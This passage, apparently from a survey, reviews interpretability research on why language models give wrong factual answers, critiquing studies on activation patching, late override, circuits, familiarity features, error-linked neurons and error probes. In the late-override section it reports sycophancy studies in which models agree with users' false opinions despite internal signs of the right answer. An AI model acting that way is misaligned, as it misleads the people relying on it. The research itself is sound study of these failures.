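A more natural source for the missing support is a run in which the model answered correctly. Ruscio and Thompson tried each question in four formats, which differed in details such as "Question:" versus "Q:". Only one format included an instruction to answer briefly. They looked for questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, which count here as known-fact errors. They searched 500 questions and found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model.

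For each pair, they copied internal states at the last position from the successful run into the failing one and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they copied states from a successful run on a different question. The table shows the share of failing runs, across the eight models, in which the gold token ranked first after the copying.

| What they copied | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|
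| State entering the last quarter of the layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
| Outputs of the MLPs in the last quarter | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
| Outputs of attention in the last quarter | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |

The copied states clearly carry something particular to the fact. The control could be stricter, though, because the other question need not involve the same relation. If a failing run on "The capital of the USA is" mainly lacked the information that a capital should come next, a state copied from a question about the capital of Japan might help, while a state from a question about a film director would not.

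The successful copies also don't show where the failing run went wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last quarter of the layers begins at layer 24, a few layers after the point where Agarwal found the country reaching the last position in the equally deep Llama-3-8B. By then the successful run has probably extracted its answer, so copying its state may just copy "Washington" itself, and the failing run could have gone wrong at any earlier step. Replacing attention and MLP outputs in a middle band of layers recovered 38.9 to 74.2% of the failures, about as many as replacing late MLP outputs did in several models.

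After the last position's state was replaced with the one from the successful run, 11% of runs still failed in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Qwen2.5-3B. The only remaining difference from the successful run was what late attention could bring over from the earlier words of the failing prompt. In these failures, the model had a state that led to the right answer in the successful run, but it lost that answer in the last quarter of the network. This is perhaps the closest these experiments come to showing a late loss of a recalled fact, but the Qwen figure is based on 18 pairs.

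The late MLPs had a clear effect in every model, but late attention did in only two. Ruscio and Thompson warn against concluding that MLPs matter more, since they didn't test the difference between the two effects. The Qwen3 runs, with 60 pairs each, gave the same order.

They also tested whether later layers use a readable trace. In 60 readable failures per model, they found the layer where the logit lens scored the gold token highest and removed that token's direction from the state. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, compared with less than 0.1 when they removed a random direction. So the trace does reach the output in some form, but it could do so without any later component responding to it, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The problem with repeated questions also applies to these results, though the Qwen3 runs gave similar numbers.

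### Late override

Researchers sometimes make a stronger claim, known as late override, that the model favours the correct answer in its middle layers and later layers reverse the choice. Readable failures don't establish this, because the correct answer can outrank eight decoys without outranking the token the model eventually outputs. The best-known evidence comes from tasks other than factual recall, so it shows at most that such a reversal can happen in a transformer.

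The idea goes back to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), in which models classified text after seeing up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative". Predictions read from the early layers with the logit lens were about as accurate as when the labels were correct. The two accuracies diverged at a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for nearly every dataset, after which accuracy with wrong labels fell.

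Stopping the computation early therefore improved accuracy. Over 14 datasets, Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J averaged 37.4% accuracy when the examples in its prompt had wrong labels. Disabling every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. Disabling only the late attention heads worked almost as well, giving 47.6%, while disabling only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. The researchers traced part of the effect to heads that attend to earlier examples similar to the current one and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct.

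This is strong evidence of a late reversal, partly because the logit lens reads the state in the same way as the model's own output. Halawi and colleagues point out that a trained probe gives weaker evidence, since it may decode information that the model never uses. But the prompt in their experiment contains the wrong answer many times. When a model is simply asked for the capital of the USA, the prompt has no false label for an attention head to copy, so any late reversal would need a different cause.

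Counting letters comes a little closer, since the prompt doesn't supply a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Probes still decoded the correct count at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Accuracy was lower at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

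Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They measure suppression as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. On questions the model got wrong, the final layer raised the probability of the favoured wrong answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers "1", and by 7% in Llama-3.2-3B.

This measure can rise without any suppression. Suppose the correct count has a probability of 1% at a middle layer and the wrong one has 2%, and these rise to 20% and 50% by the final layer. The gap grows from 1 to 30 percentage points, although the correct count has become 20 times as probable and was never ahead. A fall in the correct token's logit relative to those of the other counts would be better evidence of suppression. The probes show that the information exists, but not that the model ever favoured the correct count.

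The remaining evidence concerns sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed that the model's preferences with the opinion diverged from those without it at about layers 16 to 19.

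Wang and colleagues found that the model came to favour the correct option in these layers when it wasn't given the user's opinion, but never developed a strong preference for that option when it was. Although the paper's title describes an override, the opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from forming. That would be closer to a stage failing than to the correct answer losing a competition.

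Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested three models on a similar task, in which a user proposes a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks if it is correct. Pandey used the logit lens to compare runs where the model disagreed with runs where it agreed. For each group, Pandey averaged the log-odds of the model's answer token against its opposite at each layer, then took the difference between the two averages.

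| Model | Largest difference | Layer | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 |

In the two smaller models, the difference peaked before the last layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as the model detecting the error and then overriding it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference grew until the last layer. Pandey suggests that larger models spread the override over many layers, but this model may also have no late override. The three models come from different families, so the data can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

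The peaks in the smaller models are also ambiguous. A difference of 20 could mean that the log-odds favoured disagreement by 10 in one group and agreement by 10 in the other. In that case, the runs that ended in agreement would have favoured it all along, rather than overriding an earlier preference for disagreement. Evidence of a reversal would require those runs, taken alone, to favour disagreement in the middle layers and agreement at the end.

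Pandey gives better evidence that Gemma-2-2B detects the user's error in some form. Disabling 13 attention heads that respond to false statements raised how often the model agreed with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed about the same (69% before, 70% after). These heads apparently make the model less likely to agree with a user's false opinion, but the result doesn't show at what depth in the network the model shifts toward agreement.

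In at least one study, wrong answers formed early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines recordings that a model interprets correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption, which leaves out a decisive detail. With only the caption, the wrong interpretation typically appeared at about the depth where correct answers first emerge, and the model never revised it. Because the detail was missing, there was no correct answer for later layers to override.

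## Interventions on stages, circuits and features

Increasing the support for "Washington" in the model's final hidden state can correct an answer without showing where the error arose. Intervening on earlier parts of the network may be more informative because it can test whether a particular stage, group of attention heads or internal feature contributes to errors but not to correct answers.

### Sorting errors by the stage that failed

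In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out whether errors start in enrichment or in extraction. (This is a different Yu from the one behind the 2023 experiment on capitals.) They ran about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways, through Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Filtering left between 32,000 and 51,000 prompts for each model.

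The study treated the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer. This excludes hedges such as "not", but it can also assign the model an answer it wouldn't give. Suppose the most probable next word after "The capital of the USA is" is "the", and the first capitalised token is "New", in 40th place. The prompt then counts as an error with the answer "New". The filter removed only prompts with no capitalised token in the top 50, so some of the errors may be quite improbable outputs.

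Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the output of each MLP at the last token of the subject's name. If the gold token ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer (320th or better in Llama-2), they concluded that enrichment had worked and extraction had failed. Otherwise, they attributed the error to failed enrichment.

| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
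|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

For the vast majority of correct answers, the gold token reached the top 1%. Early and middle MLPs also gave the gold token substantial support in extraction failures, but largely because Yu and colleagues defined the group that way. They found that attention at the last position did little to favour the gold token over the subject's other attributes in either kind of error. This is weak evidence for a fault in attention, because when a model gets an answer wrong, at least one component will usually have given the gold token little support.

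### How often an unrelated token would pass

A gold token needs to reach the top 1% only once, and in Llama-2 and Pythia it has 32 layers in which to do so. If an unrelated token's rank were uniformly random and independent in each layer, its chance of passing would be

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the figure would be 24.5%. A fair number of errors could therefore count as extraction failures even though the model had retrieved nothing about the answer.

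A rough correction for chance assumes that every gold token the MLPs really retrieve passes the test, and that the others pass at the chance rate. The MLPs would then have retrieved the correct answer in about 70% of errors in Llama-2, 58% in Pythia and 11% in GPT-J. Most errors in Llama-2 and Pythia would still be extraction failures, but two-thirds of GPT-J's apparent extraction failures would have passed the test only by chance.

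Real layers depart from these assumptions in two ways, which have opposite effects on the pass rate. First, ranks aren't uniform. Answers such as "Paris" and "English" are common words, while much of the vocabulary consists of fragments and rare strings that may seldom rank high. If a typical answer had a 3% chance in each layer instead of 1%, it would pass 62% of the time over 32 layers. Second, ranks aren't independent, because neighbouring layers may promote similar tokens. If the 32 layers behaved like four independent ones, a token with a 1% chance in each would pass 4% of the time.

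The true rate for unrelated answers could therefore be well above or well below 27%, and it has to be measured. One could check how often decoys such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" reach the top 1% in the same MLP outputs at "USA". If gold tokens passed in 78% of errors and decoys in 60%, most of the apparent retrieval would require no knowledge of the subject. American decoys such as "Chicago" would make the test stricter, like the same-type decoys in Ruscio and Thompson's readability test.

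### Tracing the error and repairing it

Yu and colleagues tested their classification with a form of activation patching known as causal tracing. As they describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and record y, the log of the wrong answer's probability divided by the gold token's. For an error, y is positive.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, and keep only noise that makes the model favour the gold token. Call the new log ratio y′.
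3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one MLP or attention output with its value from the normal run. Call the result y″.

The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper-layer attention at the last position for extraction failures. This pattern agrees with the classification and was similar in all three models.

However, the written method is inconsistent in several places. It keeps noise that gives y′ < 1, although the model favours the gold token only if y′ < 0. At y′ = 0.9, the wrong answer is still about 2.5 times as probable as the right one. The direction of the patch also changes between step 3 and the explanation that follows. Step 3 puts a state from the wrong run into the noisy run, which tests whether that state can bring the error back. The explanation describes putting a state from the noisy run into the wrong run to make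 it more accurate. Both experiments are reasonable, but a component could pass one and fail the other.

The formula for the effect is also confusing. Suppose y is 2, y′ is −1 and patching gives a y″ of 0.5. The patch in step 3 has then restored y″ − y′ = 1.5 units of the error. But the paper defines the effect as y″ − y, which is −1.5, and calls it a decrease in error, even though its heatmaps show positive values. The code may well do something sensible, but readers can't tell from the text alone which experiment produced the results.

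The noise made the model favour the gold token in 55% of attempts for extraction failures, compared with 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in extraction failures the model has already retrieved the right answer and is close to giving it. But noise can't add information about the USA. If it lets "Washington" overtake "New", the intact name must have been supporting "New" more than "Washington". Many extraction failures may therefore be associated hallucinations, in which the subject's name itself makes the model favour the wrong answer. Consistent with this, the input vectors of the subject and the wrong answer were more similar in extraction failures (an inner product of 1.69) than in enrichment failures (0.81), although this is a crude measure of association.

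Yu and colleagues also state that models are less certain when enrichment fails. But they report a lower average entropy for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76). Lower entropy means a less spread-out distribution, and so more certainty.

They then tried to repair both stages through further training. The usual training loss rewards the model for giving the gold token as its final output. They added two terms, each of which applies the output matrix to intermediate outputs:

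− Σ log p(MLP, gold) − Σ log [p(attention, gold) / p(attention, wrong)]

The sums run over chosen layers. The first term rewards MLPs for promoting the gold token, and the second rewards attention for favouring it over the model's original wrong answer. Training used questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The table gives accuracy on paraphrases of those questions, followed by the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

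| Model and benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 41.8% / 82.3% | 47.6% / 95.5% |
| Pythia, Natural Questions | 37.9% / 89.9% | 46.9% / 92.4% |
| GPT-J, Natural Questions | 34.4% / 86.0% | 43.8% / 89.4% |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 44.1% / 96.5% | 48.2% / 95.6% |
| Pythia, TruthfulQA | 34.7% / 96.7% | 45.9% / 93.5% |
| GPT-J, TruthfulQA | 46.0% / 92.3% | 49.7% / 95.8% |

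The added terms helped in every case, by about 4 to 11 percentage points on the paraphrases. But this training supplies the right answers, so it could teach the model a fact it never had as easily as it could repair a faulty stage. None of the comparison methods applied the same terms to other layers, which would have tested whether the location mattered. The improvement is decent evidence that training intermediate outputs is useful, but much weaker evidence about what causes the errors.

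### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

Another approach is to test whether an existing explanation of how a model gets answers right also predicts its errors. In mechanistic interpretability, the explanation is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components that researchers think accounts for a behaviour. They test a circuit by keeping its components running and replacing the outputs of other components with stand-in values, such as averages over many prompts.

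Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions two people and repeats one of their names, as in "Katie and Vanessa went to the shop, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The right continuation is "Katie". They compared only the logits of the two names, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They then measured how often four circuits chose the same name as the full model.

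| Circuit | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hand-built circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automated) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automated) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing at random between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they usually chose the right name when the model chose the wrong one. They seem to capture the computation that solves the task but omit whatever causes the model's mistakes. This was true even of circuits found by automated methods, which aimed to match the full model's output distribution whether or not its answer was right.

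Some of this gap could arise without any special mechanism for errors, because models often make errors by narrow margins and a circuit never reproduces the model's logits exactly. If the circuit's logit difference is off by 1 in a random direction, a choice the model made by a margin of 5 logits will stay the same, but one it made by 0.3 will often flip.

Zhang and colleagues therefore matched right and wrong answers by margin. In one test, a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice science questions agreed with 80.0% of all correct choices. It agreed with 46.7% of the correct choices with matched margins, compared with 54.9% of errors, so matching removed that circuit's apparent difficulty with errors. On the name task, a gap remained in every configuration they matched, so narrow margins don't fully explain it.

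To find what was missing, they searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-built circuit, each an attention head at a particular position, and added 63. On new prompts that included 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with correct choices fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17 to 41% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement with correct choices.

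Adding the heads reproduced 137 errors, and Zhang and colleagues traced how these arose. The original circuit contains heads that normally steer later heads away from the repeated name and toward copying the other one. The added heads bring in information about the object, such as "bone", which changes that steering. Copying only the changed steering signal into the original circuit made it give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information from the object's position with its value from a prompt about a "snack" restored the right name on 107.

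These errors therefore come mostly from the same components that produce correct answers. The same heads still copy a name, but other inputs have changed which name they copy. This is closer to a different procedure in the same components than to a separate system for errors. The extra heads also run on prompts that the model gets right, where their influence is presumably too weak to change the answer.

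The task is not factual recall, because the right name is already in the prompt and the model doesn't need any stored facts about Katie. The results therefore can't show that "New York" arises in a similar way, but they do give a reason to doubt that a circuit built from correct capitals would explain the wrong ones. They also suggest a straightforward test, which is to build the circuit from correct answers and check whether it outputs "New York" when the full model does.

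### Features that register a familiar name

A model may also fail because it doesn't recognise the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and later in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often respond to something a person can name.

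The test entities were basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to the invented name "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". In the smaller Gemma model, the features separated known from unknown entities best from about layer 9 onwards.

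To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it also refused a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the state itself, but the researchers also added random features at the same strength as a control.

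The features also affect the attention heads that extract attributes during recall. These heads attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was famous, and adding the "known" feature increased it. This suggests that a stage of recall could fail when the model doesn't recognize a name, because later heads would then draw less information from it and the model would have to guess. But the experiment measured only attention, not whether correct answers became wrong.

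A familiarity signal can't explain every error. The USA is a very familiar subject, so a model that gives "New York" as its capital very probably recognises the country. The same goes for "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. Familiarity seems to better explain why a model answers a question about an obscure person at all than which wrong answer it gives about a famous one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. When they activated such features during a question about which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model named a sport instead of declining. They propose that some errors that occur without intervention arise in the same way. A name such as Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may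 be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact. On this account, whether the model answers is determined separately from what it says.

A follow-up post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the steering experiments beyond English and finds features that respond to entities across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering the familiarity features still works. The features therefore appear to indicate that the model has an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

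Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers after excluding refusals, which is closer to the question of incorrect recall. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature responded to text about unknown or undisclosed information. Its AUROC was 0.732, meaning it ranked a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 73% of the time. They didn't test whether changing this feature changes the answers. The feature may track uncertainty, which would also be present when the model guesses correctly.

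### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error at the finer scale of individual neurons. A neuron is a unit in an MLP that adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *H-Neurons* sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, the researchers divided the length of its contribution by the length of the MLP's whole output and averaged this ratio over the answer's tokens. They then trained a classifier on these ratios to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty for each neuron used so that it would rely on only a few.

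Classifiers that used selected neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 70 to 84% accuracy in six models when tested on balanced sets of new TriviaQA answers. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons were 56 to 68% accurate, which is better than chance and suggests that information about errors is spread fairly widely. The selected neurons also worked on questions about invented things in most models, with 96.7% accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B, but in Llama-3.1-8B accuracy was 43.1%, worse than chance.

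Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the neurons associated with errors by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, adopt false statements from the prompt, give up correct answers when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The increase wasn't always steady. In the smallest model, giving in to objections first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of the truth.

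This result is interesting, but none of the four tests measures how often the model answers plain factual questions incorrectly. A neuron could make a model more likely to accept that cats have feathers without making it say "New York" instead of "Washington". The random-neuron baseline also covers only detection, so it doesn't show how much scaling any small group of neurons would change these behaviours. The paper's text labels wrong answers as 1 when training the classifier, while its formula labels right answers as 1. This is probably a misprint, but it needs correcting because the label determines which neurons count as promoting errors.

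*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and did test plain questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, its classifier selected nine of 348,160 neurons and detected errors with an AUROC of 0.811. Switching those neurons off lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If they caused the errors, this should have made the model more accurate, or at least made it refuse more often. Doubling their activations gave an accuracy of 49.0%, and switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%.

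Cavus and colleagues count the fall, which is statistically significant, as support for a causal role, but it hardly supports the idea that the neurons produce false answers. Their scoring rule treats a refusal as incorrect, so the fall may only mean that the neurons make the model more willing to answer. Switching them off would then turn some right answers into refusals and lower the accuracy, while wrong answers that became refusals would leave it unchanged. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would show whether this happened. The same rule affects the search for the neurons, because a question that the model refused ten times would count as an error. Gao and colleagues had excluded such questions.

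The particular neurons also don't seem to be special. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, such a classifier picks one more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the search on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. The detection result holds up well, but the neurons are better thought of as a sample from a larger pattern of activity than as the place where errors arise.

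### Errors caused by learning new facts

All of these studies start with errors that a model already makes. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, created errors on purpose, which gives more control over what the model should know. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about half of that group and kept the other half for testing.

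The comparison models had the same training, except that the questions about one attribute concerned the remaining 1,000 people, about whom the model had learned nothing, so it had to memorise new facts to learn the answers. The table shows accuracy on that attribute for the test people.

| Attribute | Trained only on known facts | Trained on new facts for this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
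| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Main subject | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by at least half in every case, while accuracy on the other three attributes fell by no more than about three percentage points. The training data for both models included the same biographies of the test people. Many of the new errors therefore concern facts that the model had learned and could still state after slightly different training, so they closely resemble known-fact errors. The wording is also identical, which avoids the problem of paraphrases, but the two models have different weights.

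Dang and colleagues also measured attention to the person's name as the model starts its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of new facts in training rose, accuracy and attention to the name both fell. They fell faster if training contained no known facts for that attribute. A model that attends less to the name has less information about who the question concerns, so this looks like a failed stage that leaves the model to guess.

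Two interventions tested whether the change in attention matters. The first added a penalty during training that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on a separate set of real facts from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the subject's name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. Dang and colleagues explain that training on known facts normally increases attention to names and that the penalty blocks this increase too. If so, the amount of attention to the name can't be the only cause of the errors. The penalty restricts everything attention passes on, including information from the rest of the question.

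The second intervention changed the order of the training data, not the network itself. The model trained first on new facts for every attribute, then on a small batch of known facts. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same data at random worked less well. Training on known facts last also restored attention to names, and much of the benefit remained for an attribute that the final batch left out. That batch contained no questions about the people in the test, so it can't have taught the model the test facts. The model had retained those facts, and the earlier training had mainly disrupted its access to them.

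## What hidden states and error detectors separate

Interventions change a model's internal states to see whether its answers change. A less demanding method trains a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the unaltered states. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between correct answers and made-up ones. If a classifier can detect that difference, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model processes the two kinds of answer differently.

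### From a difference in states to a difference in mechanism

A classifier that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones using hidden states shows only that the states differ. Suppose a model produces every capital by adding up contributions from the country and the relation, and wrong answers tend to win by smaller margins. A classifier could use the margin in the final state to catch many errors, even though the same mechanism produced the right and wrong answers. It could also rely on how famous the subject is, since models make more errors about obscure people, or on the type of question, since some relations are harder than others. A classifier that predicted errors better than margin, fame and question type would be more interesting, but it would still show only that the states contain additional information about errors, not that a separate mechanism produces them.

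A probe's failure to find a difference is also hard to interpret. A linear probe can miss a difference that a more flexible classifier would find, and a probe at the last layer can miss one that existed only at layer 10. Two different recall procedures might also produce similar hidden states once each has reached an answer.

### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues argue in the opposite direction. They hold that associated hallucinations come from the same process as correct recall, so detectors miss them, while unassociated hallucinations come from a different process and are easy to detect. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of their 12,293 questions correctly, and Mistral-7B answered 3,354. Of Mistral's errors, 1,284 were associated and 7,655 (86%) were unassociated. In LLaMA, 84% of errors were unassociated.

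Every question asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers chose relations with one definite answer that a model can't easily guess from the form of a name. This makes the data cleaner but narrow. It includes no questions about birthplaces, so the example of Obama and Chicago is only an illustration.

They measured how far three interventions shifted the output probabilities: corrupting the MLP computations at the subject's tokens, blocking attention from the last position to the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupting the state at the last position. For correct answers, the largest shifts came from intervening on the subject in early layers, attention in middle layers and the last position in late layers, the order Geva and colleagues had described. Associated errors showed large shifts in the same places, and unassociated errors showed smaller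 ones.

Measurements on unaltered runs showed a similar pattern. In LLaMA, the average length of the state vectors at the subject's tokens for associated errors was about 0.99 times that for correct answers. For unassociated errors the ratio was about 0.96 at the first layer and fell further in the middle layers. Attention carried about as much from the subject to the last position for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors.

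The groups differed most in their hidden states at the last position. In early layers, the states for two prompts from the same group had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, presumably because the prompts share most of their words. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Subject information seems to push the states apart less for unassociated errors than for the other two groups.

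Cheang and colleagues then trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried predicting correctness from the answer's probability and from the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, neither of which uses internal states. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
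|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The best probe for unassociated errors in LLaMA scored 0.93, but page views alone scored 0.87. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, leaving about 5% correct. The probe could therefore be detecting mostly that the model has little information about an obscure person. That signal is useful for a monitor, but it would also appear when the model made a lucky guess about the same person.

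Training the models to refuse gave a similar result. LLaMA was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, nearly the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals on new associated errors to only 33%, and the model then refused 23.5% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors.

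### How much the labels decide in advance

Some of these results follow from how the errors are labeled. A wrong answer counts as associated only if blocking attention to the subject shifts the output by more than the average for correct answers. The later finding that blocking attention causes large shifts for associated errors and small ones for unassociated errors therefore largely repeats the labeling test. The same applies, less strictly, to measurements of how much information attention carries from the subject.

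The other two interventions don't block attention, but they are only a partly independent check on the labels. The prompts all end with the subject's name followed by "is", as in "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Information about Joe Biden can get from the name to "is", where the model predicts the answer, only through attention. If blocking that route barely changes the output, corrupting the name will usually have little effect too, because the attention heads are moving little information from it.

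The test at the last position could be more independent, depending on how the state is corrupted. If the replacement state comes from a run with a corrupted name, it differs from the original only in what attention brought over from the name, so the test repeats the first one. Random noise would avoid this, but the size of the shift might then depend mostly on how strongly the model favoured its answer.

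The vector lengths at the subject are better evidence, because the label doesn't use them. But they already differed at the first layer, before the model could have done much recall, which suggests that the names themselves differ. Associated errors, like correct answers, mostly concern popular people, so comparing only equally popular subjects would show whether the lengths are related to how the model produced the answer.

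The measure of the shift also mixes dependence on the subject with confidence. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distribution p and the distribution q after blocking:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that blocking the subject leaves each with a probability of 50%. If the model originally gave its answer 90%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and blocked predictions is 0.102. If it gave its answer 60%, the divergence is 0.005, about a twentieth as much. The subject made the model's answer more probable in both cases, but only the confident answer would be likely to pass the threshold for an associated error. Associated errors are therefore partly selected for confidence, which helps explain why answer probability doesn't distinguish them from correct answers.

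Another difficulty is that the researchers split the wrong answers at this threshold but not the correct ones, about half of which fall below it if the shifts are spread evenly around the average. It would be fairer to compare associated errors with correct answers above the threshold, and unassociated errors with correct answers below it. If a probe trained on unassociated errors also flagged most of the correct answers below the threshold, it would be detecting weak use of the subject rather than falsehood. LLaMA's refusal of 29.5% of correct answers after training hints at this, but nobody has checked whether those answers fall below the threshold.

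### The difference that remains

One advantage of the selection is that associated errors resemble correct answers in probability and popularity, so comparing the two roughly controls for both. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 in LLaMA (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contain some other information that helps to separate them. The separation is weak in practice, since at a threshold of 0.5 the detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

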